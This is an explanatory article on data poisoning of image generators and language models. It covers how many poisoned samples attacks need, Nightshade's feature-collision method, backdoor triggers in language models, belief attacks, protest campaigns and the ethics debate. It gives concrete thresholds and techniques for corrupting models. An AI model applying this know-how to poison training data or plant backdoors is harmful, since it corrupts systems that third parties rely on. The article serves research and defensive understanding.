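# Malicious data poisoning of large generative models, and how many poisoned samples it takes

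## What is data poisoning, and how is the amount of poison measured?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker makes harmful training examples, or alters existing ones, and leaves them where a developer will collect them. The developer unknowingly trains on them, and the finished model misbehaves. The technique is older than generative AI, but it became a more pressing concern once developers began to train image generators and chatbots on billions of pictures and pages from the open web, where anyone can publish. Whether an outsider could damage such a model depends largely on how many poisoned samples the training data must contain before the model changes. A poisoned sample is one training example, either an image with its caption or a text document, that an attacker made or altered for the attack.

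Other attacks mislead a finished model through its input, without touching the training data. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Adversarial examples are inputs with changes that are too slight for a person to notice but cause a wrong answer, and jailbreaks are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. Both require someone to supply the doctored input each time. Poison alters the model itself, so it can affect people who have never had contact with the attacker, and a developer may have to retrain from scratch to remove it, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026).

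### How the models learn from web data

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion learns from pairs of images and captions. The caption is usually the ALT text, a short description that a web page shows if the image fails to load. In training, the model receives an image with random noise added and learns to remove the noise, using the caption as a guide. Over many millions of pairs, it learns to connect words with visual features. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that the datasets for Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 hold between 500 million and 5 billion images. The collectors typically checked little beyond running an automatic test that drops pairs whose caption is poor or doesn't fit the image.

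Language models learn from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, by predicting each token from the ones before it. Nobody has to label the text, so the corpus can be enormous. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes corpora of trillions of tokens, with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of billions of web pages, as a typical source. Before training, developers strip out menus, remove duplicates and filter for quality and toxicity, so some poison will never reach the model. The inclusion probability is the chance that a sample placed on the web ends up in the final training data.

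Pretraining is the first and largest stage. It starts from random parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and can take months. For a language model, the result is a base model, which continues text fluently but is of little use as an assistant. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant by first training it on example instructions and answers, and then tuning it towards the answers people prefer. This tuning also teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

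Fine-tuning means further training a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Shan and colleagues mention home users who fine-tune an image model on 10 to 20 pictures to copy one artist's style. Continued training is larger in scale. A developer updates an existing model on newly collected data to avoid the cost of training a new one from scratch. The first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 GPU hours to train, at a cost of about 600,000 US dollars, and its developers trained versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 from earlier versions.

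An outsider can poison pretraining data by putting content on the web, but poisoning the later training stages requires access to some part of the developer's pipeline, according to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) note in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that companies often check their post-training data by hand, whereas a pretraining corpus is too large to verify in full.

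### Four attacker goals

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a word, phrase or pattern the attacker chose. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models that write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

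A concept attack aims to make an image model draw the wrong thing for an everyday word, without using a trigger. Shan and colleagues give the example of cat pictures with captions about dogs. If the training data contains enough of them, a user who asks for a dog running in snow gets a cat.

A belief attack similarly shifts what a language model says about a fact, a product or a person. Zhang and colleagues tried to make models favor HP printers over Epson ones and state that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. Here too, every user who asks about the topic is exposed.

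Untargeted degradation lowers a model's quality across the board. For instance, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) corrupted a share of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. This differs from the gibberish backdoor, which is meant to leave the model working normally unless someone types the trigger.

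The goals also differ in how much clean data contradicts the poison. An attacker who targets "dog" competes with every correctly captioned dog picture in the dataset. But an invented trigger phrase may appear nowhere else in the corpus, leaving hardly any clean documents to train the model how to respond to it.

### Counts and rates

The poison count is the number of poisoned samples in the training data. The poison rate is the poisoned share of all training data, measured in either samples or tokens. The sample-based rate is the share of images or documents that carry poison. Graf and colleagues define the token-based rate as the fraction of pretraining tokens drawn from poison examples.

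For text, the share of poison can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by samples or by length. Graf and colleagues studied poison in the form of comments under existing web pages, averaging 37.5 words each. If one comment of that length sits on a page of 1,000 words, the whole page counts as one poisoned document, although less than 4% of its text is poison.

The same number of poisoned documents can also correspond to very different rates, depending on the size of the training set. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training tokens for their 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for their 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on about twenty times as much text. A low rate can still amount to a lot of text. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker 0.1% of the tokens,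 or a billion in every trillion.

### Measures of success

The attack success rate is the share of test outputs that show the behaviour the attacker wanted. For example, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. If 90 of 100 outputs after the trigger were in German, the attack success rate would be 90%. For images, Shan and colleagues used both an automatic classifier and human judges to check whether the picture showed the right thing. Success is measured less directly for belief attacks. Zhang and colleagues took two sentences that differ only in which product they call better, and counted a success when the model gave the attacker's version the higher probability. A model can pass that test without ever stating the claim to a user unprompted, so a sample count from a belief attack is not directly comparable with one from an attack measured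 by the model's outputs.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model, having read the tokens before it, gave to the token that actually stands in place $i$. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and at one in a hundred the figure would be 100. Lower is better.

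High perplexity can mean two different things in this literature, depending on whose text the researchers score. For a gibberish backdoor they score what the poisoned model writes. Zhang and colleagues called a response gibberish if its perplexity under a separate judge model exceeded 100, and Souly and colleagues treated a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. For untargeted degradation they score clean text that neither model has trained on. Halder and colleagues compare the poisoned model with a clean one of the same design and training length:

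$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{poisoned}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{clean}}} - 1$$

If the clean model scored 10 and the poisoned one 10.5, the degradation would be 5%.

### Why bigger models come with bigger corpora

Larger language models are usually trained on more text, which makes it hard to study the effect of model size or training data alone. The standard rule for scaling them comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a study of more than 400 models. It found that to make the best use of a given amount of computation, developers should double the number of training tokens whenever they double the number of parameters. This works out to about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call a training run at this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after the study's own model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

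The near-constant ratio follows from the shape of the fitted curve. With $N$ now standing for parameters and $D$ for training tokens, van Duijn and colleagues give the model's prediction error as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

and the computation as $C \approx 6ND$. Minimising $L$ for a given $C$ makes the best ratio $D/N$ grow as $C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are close to each other, so the exponent is close to zero. With the fitted values of 0.34 and 0.28, ten times the computation raises the best ratio by only about a quarter.

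Commercial developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run. The research group Epoch AI lists 214 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3 70B and 554 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and van Duijn and colleagues put Llama 3 8B at about 1,875. A poisoning experiment at the Chinchilla ratio therefore mixes the poison with much less clean text than many commercial models of the same size are trained on.

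### Two hypotheses about scale

Dilution is the weakening of a fixed amount of poison as clean data is added, and researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. For a given attack and target success level, let $n(D)$ be the smallest number of poisoned samples that reaches the target in a corpus of $D$ samples. One hypothesis, proportional dilution, is that $n(D) = rD$ for some constant rate $r$, so the number needed grows in proportion to the corpus. The other, a fixed count, is that $n(D) = k$, a constant that doesn't depend on corpus size.

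Take an invented case in which 100 poisoned samples suffice in a corpus of 1 million.

| Corpus size | Needed under proportional dilution | Needed under a fixed count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 (0.01%) | 100 (0.01%) |
| 100 million | 10,000 (0.01%) | 100 (0.0001%) |
| 1 billion | 100,000 (0.01%) | 100 (0.00001%) |

The two answers agree on the small corpus where somebody might have run the experiment, but they differ by a factor of a thousand at a billion samples. The number needed could also fall between them. If it grew with the square root of the corpus size, the attacker would need about 3,200 samples in a corpus of a billion.

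Only an experiment that varies the size of the corpus can show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens and, in their main experiments, used the same 0.1% of poison, so those results are compatible with either hypothesis. Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as the corpus grew, and found that 250 were enough for their gibberish backdoor at every size they tried.

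### The older percentages

Before these experiments, most people thought of the poison required as a percentage of the training data. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the work of Souly and colleagues, says the existing assumption was that larger models require proportionally more poisoned data. The best-known thresholds came from research on classifiers, models that sort inputs into fixed categories. According to Shan and colleagues, a backdoor in a classifier required poisoning more than about 5% of the training set, and an indiscriminate attack, which tries to make the classifier worse overall, required more than about 20%. One backdoor attack on an image generator required poisoning half the dataset.

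Such percentages seem impractical for datasets collected from the web. LAION-Aesthetic, a popular dataset for training image models, has 600 million image-text pairs, so 5% would be 30 million poisoned images and 20% would be 120 million. Even the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues allowed their attacker would be 15 billion of the roughly 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, or about 9 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

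The arithmetic is sound, but its conclusion holds only if clean data dilutes the poison in proportion to its amount. The classifier experiments could not establish that for a generator trained on hundreds of millions of images. Shan and colleagues designed Nightshade on the different premise that an attacker who wants to corrupt what a model generates for one word has to outweigh only the clean images connected with that word.

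## Could tools made for artists be turned against model developers?

Nightshade comes from a University of Chicago lab led by the computer scientists Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng. An earlier program from the lab, Fawkes, altered photographs to thwart facial recognition. In 2022, according to Scientific American, worried artists began emailing the lab for help against image generators, and it then built Glaze and, later, Nightshade. Both tools slightly change an image's pixels to mislead a model during training, but they have different aims, and only Nightshade would be of much use to a saboteur.

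### What the two tools are for

Glaze protects one artist's style. If an imitator fine-tunes a model on pictures the artist has run through Glaze, the model learns a different style from the one people see. According to *Data Poisoning as Resistance* (Schöttner, 2026), a student presentation on both tools, this works only if the artist can protect all or most of the images the imitator will use. The poison rate by samples is then close to 100%. An artist can achieve that for a portfolio, and the damage is limited to the imitator's own copy of the model.

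Nightshade is meant to corrupt the base model, and so to affect everyone who uses it. For example, a picture of a car treated with Nightshade, or "shaded", teaches the model that cars have four legs and a tail, like a cow. Shading does not hide an artist's style. The developers recommend on their official download page, *Download Nightshade* (University of Chicago, 2024), that artists at risk of imitation not post shaded work unless they have also treated it with Glaze.

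The tools are meant as a deterrent. Zhao said that Shan and colleagues were giving creators a way to push back against unauthorised training, and that the real issue was consent and compensation. If scraped pictures could ruin an expensive model, developers have a reason to pay for pictures or leave them alone.

### The estimate of October 2023

MIT Technology Review's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI* appeared on 23 October 2023, before the app's release. In the article, Zhao admitted that people might abuse the technique, but said attackers would need thousands of poisoned samples to do real damage to larger, more powerful models, because those models train on billions of samples. Vitaly Shmatikov, a Cornell professor who studies AI model security and was not involved in the work, said that researchers knew of no robust defences yet. Shmatikov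 added that nobody had seen a poisoning attack on a modern model in the wild, but that it could be "just a matter of time".

"Real damage" could mean one corrupted word or a model that fails on most prompts, and the two might take very different numbers of poisoned samples. The same article describes an experiment in which 300 poisoned samples made Stable Diffusion draw cats when prompted with "dog".

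Zhao's reason is also hard to reconcile with Nightshade's premise, which implies that the billions of images unrelated to the target word should matter little. On a charitable reading, Zhao may have been thinking only of images of the target concept. Shan and colleagues say a typical concept has thousands of training images, so an attacker who had to match them roughly one for one would also need thousands.

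Even if the estimate is right, a determined attacker could produce five thousand images, which is only one in a million in a dataset of 5 billion. The estimate also applies to artists. Eva Toorenent, an illustrator who has used Glaze, told MIT Technology Review that AI companies would think twice because they risked "destroying their entire model". A saboteur with the same number of images could do as much damage as artists could, and a large model that can absorb anything a saboteur is likely to produce is at little risk from artists either. Artists do have the advantage of numbers, because thousands of people can contribute a few pictures each.

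### What a saboteur shares with an artist

An artist using Nightshade and an attacker both plant a false association in a picture, post it and wait for a developer's crawler, the program that collects material from the web. Neither needs access to the developer's systems or has to give a name, and the crawler can't detect why somebody posted a picture. Shawn Shan, the lead student on the project, told the journalist Keegan in *Meet Nightshade* that the team had designed the poison to be very hard to separate from the good data on artists' websites. It would be just as hard to separate if anyone else used the method.

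A saboteur can pick a subject for its commercial or political value and concentrate every poisoned sample on it, while artists apply Nightshade to whatever they happen to draw, in whatever quantity they draw it. Shan and colleagues described how a company might do this by making a model draw Teslas when users ask for luxury cars. Asked about such uses, Shan compared Nightshade to digital rights management, the software locks that protect copyrighted files and that companies have also misused. Shan accepted that there might be collateral damage from "a certain company doing things" but thought that giving artists a tool was worth it.

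Florian Tramèr, a computer security researcher, also suggested in an interview with IEEE Spectrum that a firm might poison a language model for advertising, so that a search engine built on it would favor the firm's brand, and that some people might poison models purely to troll. Governments may have motives too. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study from an Israeli security institute, treats poisoning as a major strategic vulnerability because intelligence analysis, military operations and critical infrastructure now depend on AI.

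Ownership of the images is more a moral difference between artists and saboteurs than a technical one. An artist alters their own work, which does harm only if a developer takes it, while a saboteur can use anybody's pictures, or generate new ones, and wants the developer to take them.

For this reason, a filter that catches the poison helps the artists but defeats a saboteur. If companies detect shaded images and leave them out, Shan told Keegan, "we also win in those cases", because the artists never wanted their work in the dataset. A developer can therefore satisfy the artists by discarding every suspicious image, though it loses some data. That would not satisfy saboteurs, who would presumably look for poison that the filter misses.

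### Does the app itself help a saboteur?

An attacker can run a concept attack without Nightshade by using ordinary pictures with false captions. But Shan told Keegan that such pairs are fairly easy to remove, because both people and many automatic systems can detect the mismatch. In a Nightshade picture, a person still recognises what the caption names, but a model extracts the features of something else. Shan and colleagues found that Nightshade also takes fewer samples than mislabelling does. A saboteur with plenty of images may gain little from needing fewer samples, but would still benefit from the concealment.

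However, the app gives its users few choices. According to the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, they choose the image, the strength of the changes, how long the computer spends searching for effective ones, the output folder and a one-word tag for the picture's subject. The app suggests a tag, which the user can correct. The guide lists no setting for what the subject should turn into. Having the app choose this is practical, because the attack is strongest when all the poisoned pictures of cars push the model towards the same wrong subject, and users who have never met could not otherwise coordinate. Someone with only the app could therefore damage a model's output for "luxury car" but could not make it produce advertisements for Tesla. Crude mislabelling and the method in the paper both let the attacker choose the replacement.

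In October 2023, MIT Technology Review reported that the team was making Nightshade open source so that others could build their own versions. The version released on 18 January 2024 was a ready-to-run Windows and Mac program under a software licence, and the download page has no source code. In a forum thread for the painting program Krita, *Add a Glaze/Nightshade Filter to Krita?*, one user called the lack of source code the biggest obstacle to building the tools into other software. It is less clear whether the team has shared research code separately.

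Withholding the code would stop only unskilled attackers, because the paper describes the method. In posts quoted in Capacity Media's *University of Chicago researchers unleash AI poison*, the developers wrote that anyone was free to read the paper and build on it, and that they hoped people would use the technique ethically and "not for malicious attacks". Shan and colleagues also told AI companies about the attack before they published it.

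### The ethical and legal dispute

The argument for Nightshade is that artists have few other options. Image owners can join an opt-out list or post a directive asking crawlers to stay away, but the Nightshade team objects that nobody can enforce either measure or verify that a company has complied, according to Capacity Media. Toorenent similarly told MIT Technology Review that opt-out schemes burden artists with cumbersome procedures and leave the power with the companies. On this view, a deterrent is a way to get developers to negotiate. Junfeng Yang, a Columbia computer scientist who was not involved in the project, thought Nightshade could have a big impact if it made companies more willing to pay royalties.

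The most serious objection is that a corrupted base model can harm third parties who had no say in how the developer collected its data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* gives the example of hospitals, banks and government agencies, whose systems often rely on narrower datasets and fewer security checks. Schöttner cites success rates of 65 to 85% for attacks with 200 to 400 poisoned images on medical-imaging datasets of 100,000 to a million. These examples have little to do with Nightshade, since a painting treated with it is unlikely to end up in a medical dataset. Nightshade is more likely to harm ordinary users of image generators and small firms that build products on a free base model. The hospital example is a stronger objection to campaigns to spread false text, which could end up in a general-purpose model that a hospital later adopts.

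Defenders of poisoning sometimes call it civil disobedience. An essay from The Conversation, reposted by SoylentNews in April 2026 as *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?*, compares it to Rosa Parks's refusal to sit at the back of a bus and to hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls during labour disputes. The second comparison is closer. Parks acted openly, whereas the Nightshade guide recommends against marking images as shaded, because developers would then filter them out. The salt also reached hotel guests, just as poisoning can affect people who use the model. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, finds it hard to regard such methods as resistance to the exploitation of creative work, even though manipulating a model is often easy.

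The law is unsettled. According to the same essay, criminal penalties might apply under American or British computer-misuse law, and interfering with a model would probably breach the AI company's terms of service. Schöttner points to two German offences, unlawful alteration of data and computer sabotage, which depends partly on intent to put someone at a disadvantage. An artist who edits their own picture before uploading it has not altered anyone else's data, so a prosecutor would probably have to rely on intent. Saying publicly that the aim is to break a company's model could therefore count against the artist. Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, a Spanish newspaper article of November 2026, also raises the unresolved question of who is liable if a poisoned model harms a third party.

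Existing regulation mostly concerns model developers, not artists. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them resistant to manipulation of the training data and to check where the data came from. Neither requirement settles whether artists may poison their own pictures.

An arms race is also possible. Experts told Scientific American that neither Glaze nor Nightshade is a long-term solution for artists' livelihoods. Shan expected companies to try filters and more robust training methods, and researchers have since built tools that detect or remove the protective changes. Saboteurs can also use any improvements that the artists' side publishes in response.

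AI companies have said very little. Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI did not answer MIT Technology Review's questions in 2023. For a later article in the magazine, only OpenAI replied. A spokesperson said the company was always looking for ways to make its systems more robust against "this type of abuse". 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"* presents the remark as a sign that the tools work. The remark is weak evidence of that, because a company would say much the same about an attack that had never succeeded.

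### From artists' tools to protest campaigns

Shan and colleagues counted 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in its first five days. That is many times Zhao's "thousands" of poisoned samples, but it counts copies of the tool rather than poisoned pictures. Each picture treated with Nightshade poisons only one concept, so even a large number of pictures could leave most concepts with very few samples each.

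Since then, the protest has spread from images to text and code, and some protesters now aim for sabotage instead of deterrence. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links on their pages that lead AI crawlers to poisoned training data. Futurism reports that the material is code with logic errors and other bugs. On its website, the group says it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which it considers a threat to the human species. An anonymous member told The Register that the participants work for major American AI companies. The member called the project a weapon, arguing that regulation can no longer stop a technology that has spread worldwide. The group does not claim to be protecting its own work, and licence fees would not satisfy it.

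Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reports that five people are behind Poison Fountain and that they were inspired by Anthropic's research, the work by Souly and colleagues. The essay from The Conversation makes a similar connection, saying that 250 documents could compromise the outputs of models of any size. Both go beyond the finding, which concerned a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Poison Fountain is attempting untargeted degradation, and its faulty code has to compete with all the working code in the corpus. The figure of 250 doesn't indicate how much faulty code that would take.

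Nepenthes, a program by a developer who goes by Aaron, traps crawlers that ignore a site's instructions in an endless maze of pages and can feed them computer-generated gibberish. Aaron began planning it after Facebook's crawler hit his site more than 30 million times, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*. A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) credits such groups with making DuckDuckGo's AI search summary report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Wilkowski gives a similar example from Google's AI Overviews, which in February 2026 still described a cat named Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese.

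These pranks worked on products that millions of people use, but they are poor evidence of poisoned training. An AI search summary draws on web pages that the system retrieves when someone asks a question. A false page can put an error in the summary the day it is published, and the error can go away once the page is removed, without any change to the model's parameters.

No public evidence shows that Nightshade, Poison Fountain or the Reddit groups have damaged a commercial model through its training data. Shan and colleagues demonstrated their attack on models they trained or fine-tuned themselves. The lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models, and a company that found poisoned samples in its own data would have little reason to announce it.

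## How many poisoned images does it take to corrupt an image generator?

In the experiments behind Nightshade, about 100 poisoned images were enough to corrupt a model's output for a single everyday word. However, most of those models were given very few correct pictures of the word in the same round of training. Based on the same team's measurements, corrupting a word in a model trained from scratch on a full web dataset would probably take fewer than 5,000 images for most words and about 20,000 for common ones. Making a model fail on most prompts requires poisoning a much larger share of the data.

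### Concept sparsity

Shan and colleagues counted how often individual words occur in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million image-text pairs. They use "concept" to mean an ordinary word or phrase for an object or a style, such as "dog" or "fantasy art". "Dog" appears in about 0.1% of the captions, or 600,000 images, but more than 92% of concepts each appear in less than 0.04%, or fewer than 240,000 images. They call this scarcity of data per concept "concept sparsity".

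Counting only the captions that name a concept understates how much clean data the concept has, because a picture captioned "golden retriever puppy" also teaches a model what dogs look like. Shan and colleagues therefore did a second count that included closely related words. The shares were higher but still small for most concepts.

Because of sparsity, an attacker may need far fewer poisoned images than the older percentages suggest. Matching the number of correct dog pictures would take 600,000 poisoned images, a fiftieth of what the old 5% threshold implied. More than 90% of concepts would take less than half as many as dogs.

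The number of poisoned images an attacker needs may grow with the dataset. A developer who collects ten times as many pictures in the same way will collect about ten times as many pictures of dogs. Sparsity alone implies only that the attacker needs to poison a small percentage of the dataset, not that this percentage falls as datasets grow.

### How a few images can outweigh many

Poisoned images can influence a model more than their share of the training data would suggest, because an attacker can make their effects consistent. Unpoisoned pictures of dogs differ in breed, pose and background. Their captions mention sofas, owners and grass as well as dogs, and some captions are wrong. Each picture therefore changes the model's parameters in a slightly different direction, and many of the changes partly cancel out. An attacker can make every poisoned picture change the parameters in the same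 direction, for instance so that the prompt "dog" produces images more like cats.

Plain mislabelling relies on this alone. Nightshade adds a second element by altering the picture itself. Before training, a component called a feature extractor converts each picture into a compact set of numbers that represent its visual content. Nightshade looks for a small change to a dog picture that brings those numbers close to the numbers for a cat:

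$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(x^{a})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert<p$$

Here $x$ is the dog picture, $\delta$ the change, $F$ the feature extractor, $x^{a}$ a picture of a cat, and $p$ a limit on how visible the change may be. The model then learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

The calculation depends on the feature extractor $F$, and an attacker may not know which one a developer uses. Shan and colleagues found that poison computed for one model still worked on others, though less reliably. But Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), from the same Chicago lab, write in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* that such poison probably has little effect on models other than the one it was made for.

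Part of the explanation may be that popular image models were unusually alike in 2023. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion all share one feature extractor. The 2.x versions kept the extractor's encoding half, and SDXL, a later and larger model, retrained the extractor without changing its design. Poisoned images made for one of these models therefore had a good chance of working on another. A model with a very different extractor would presumably be harder to attack this way.

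### The experiments of 2023

Shan and colleagues attacked four image generators. They trained one from scratch on 1 million image-text pairs. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, were already fully pretrained, and the team trained each on 100,000 more pairs. Across the four models, they tried to corrupt 121 concepts, a mix of objects and art styles.

Plain mislabelling took 500 to 1,000 images per concept. Nightshade needed about 100, and fewer than that for SDXL.

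The damage also spread to related words. Poisoning "dog" spoiled pictures of puppies, huskies and wolves, and an attack on "fantasy art" affected prompts for a dragon or for a castle from *The Lord of the Rings*. The effect was stronger for concepts closer in meaning to the target, so a user could not avoid the attack by choosing a synonym.

The spread is a drawback for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) describes poisoning that makes a model produce unsafe pictures in response to harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat". The effect also spread to prompts the researchers had not targeted, which made the attack easier to notice. They traced the spread to similarity between concepts.

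### The 2% rule

Shan and colleagues also varied how much clean data the model had on the target concept and measured how many poisoned images a successful attack needed. The number rose linearly, at about 2% of the clean samples for the concept. This is the paper's most informative result about scale because it covers a range of clean-data amounts instead of one fixed mixture.

To corrupt the model's output when they make up only 2% of the examples for dogs, poisoned samples must each have many times the influence of a clean one. If the model averaged its examples, 98% of what it learned about dogs would still come from images of dogs. Nightshade's samples are consistent and optimised, which is meant to give them this extra influence.

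If a concept makes up a share $c$ of a corpus of $D$ images, the rule gives

$$n(D) \approx 0.02\,c\,D$$

This is proportional dilution, with the constant rate $r = 0.02c$. For "dog", where $c$ is 0.001, that is one poisoned image for every 50,000 in the dataset. Concept sparsity keeps the rate very low, but the number of poisoned images needed still grows with the dataset. The web's size therefore protects a concept, but only through the part of the web that concerns it.

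The average target concept had about 2,260 clean samples in the data for the model trained from scratch, so 2% is about 45 poisoned images. At web scale, the average was about 986,000 clean samples, so 2% is about 20,000 poisoned images. That average is higher than the 600,000 literal mentions of "dog", presumably because the targets were common concepts and the count included related words.

| Case | Clean images of the concept | Poisoned images at 2% |
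|---|---|---|
| Average target, model trained on 1 million pairs | 2,260 | 45 |
| Concept in 0.04% of LAION-Aesthetic captions | 240,000 | 4,800 |
| "Dog" in LAION-Aesthetic captions | 600,000 | 12,000 |
| Average target at web scale | 986,000 | 20,000 |

Only the top row is close to what Shan and colleagues measured. The others are extrapolations, and the bottom one assumes that the same linear relationship holds for a concept with about 436 times as much clean data. The team measured the 2% on one model, the one they trained from scratch. The lab later repeated the attack on other models but did not retest how the required number of poisoned images grows with clean data.

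The real figure could be higher or lower. A full-scale dataset probably contains many near-duplicates and badly captioned pictures, which would make its clean data less effective than expected for its size. But a larger model might learn the rare, correct details of a concept better and so resist a small share of poisoned images. The size of the dataset is also uncertain. Ding and colleagues describe LAION-Aesthetics as having 120 million pairs, not 600 million. At the same 0.1%, that would mean 120,000 dog images and 2,400 poisoned images.

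With those reservations, Zhao's estimate of "thousands" is fairly accurate for one concept. More than 92% of concepts fall below the row with 4,800 images, and only common ones such as "dog" reach five figures. The estimate seems much too low if "real damage" means a model that fails on most prompts.

No comparable experiment has tested a concept attack on an image generator trained from scratch on hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes a test at that scale, but on a model that judges which caption fits a picture. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million pairs, with poisoned ones before training the model. The attack succeeded 60% of the time with only 0.00025% of the dataset poisoned.

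The attack aimed to make the model misclassify one particular picture. Almost nothing else in the dataset would teach the model the right label for that picture, whereas hundreds of thousands of captions would teach it what a dog looks like. The result shows that 1,000 poisoned pairs can succeed among 400 million clean ones when few of the clean pairs counteract them, but not that 1,000 poisoned images would be enough to corrupt the concept "dog".

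### Why the figure of 100 applies to updates

The best-known result, fewer than 100 poisoned images for SDXL, comes from an update to a pretrained model. If "dog" appears in 0.1% of captions, an update of 100,000 image-caption pairs contains about 100 correct dog pictures. Adding 100 poisoned ones would make half of the pictures captioned "dog" poisoned. However, the paper's appendix gives the update size as 50,000 pairs. With only about 50 correct dog pictures, two thirds of the "dog" pictures would be poisoned.

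So although SDXL had learned from hundreds of millions of images, the attacker's images competed directly with a roughly equal number of dog pictures. The result is therefore weaker evidence of vulnerability at web scale than it first appears.

The 2% rule does not fit this case. The attack took about 100 poisoned images, but 2% of the update alone would be only two, and 2% of the 600,000 dog images in LAION-Aesthetic would be 12,000. Earlier training evidently gives a concept some protection, but much less than the same images would give if they were mixed in with the poison.

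This makes updates the more attractive target. Each one gives an attacker another chance to poison the model, with less clean data to outweigh the poison. But a commercial update may be far larger than 100,000 pairs. An update of 10 million pairs would contain about 10,000 correctly captioned dog images, and neither the count of 100 nor the 2% rule reliably predicts how many poisoned images it would take to corrupt the model.

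Most later research has also concerned fine-tuning, meaning small training runs on top of finished models. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a review of attacks on image generators, describes current attacks as mainly limited to fine-tuning. A low poison count in this literature is often due to a small training set.

### Making the whole model fail

When Shan and colleagues poisoned many concepts at once, the model began to fail on prompts unrelated to any of them. This took 250 concepts with 100 poisoned images each. Those 25,000 images made up 20% of the data when added to an update of 100,000 clean pairs. For the model trained from scratch, the team reported the effect with 500 concepts, or 50,000 poisoned images alongside 1 million clean ones (about 5% of the data).

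Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment and tried to explain the failure, which they call model implosion. Their explanation concerns cross-attention, the part of an image generator that connects the words of a prompt with visual features. They treat its training as matching two networks, one of word meanings and one of visual features, with the image-text pairs as examples of correct matches. A training set scores higher on their measure, alignment difficulty, when those examples are harder to reconcile.

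One poisoned concept barely changes this score. The model learns that "bird" means chandelier and handles everything else as before. Ding and colleagues prove that the score rises as more concepts are poisoned. They conjecture that at a high enough score no practical model can learn all the matches, so training produces a distorted compromise that connects ordinary words with meaningless visual features. The proof doesn't cover this conjecture, which rests on experiments.

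In those experiments they updated models with 50,000 pairs, including only 40 poisoned images per concept. They then asked each model for pictures of 1,000 common things, at least half of which they had not poisoned. For poison made of plainly mislabelled images, the table gives the share of pictures that both matched the prompt and passed an automatic test of visual quality.

| Poisoned concepts | Poisoned images | Share of the update | Usable pictures, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Usable pictures, SDXL |
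|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 89% | 88% |
| 100 | 4,000 | 8% | 18% | 50% |
| 250 | 10,000 | 20% | 17% | 46% |
| 500 | 20,000 | 40% | 12% | 38% |

Most of the damage came with the first 100 poisoned concepts, a share well below the 20% in the earlier experiment. With 100 concepts poisoned on SDXL, pictures matched the prompt about as often for untouched concepts (57%) as for poisoned ones (56%). Both figures had been 88% before the attack.

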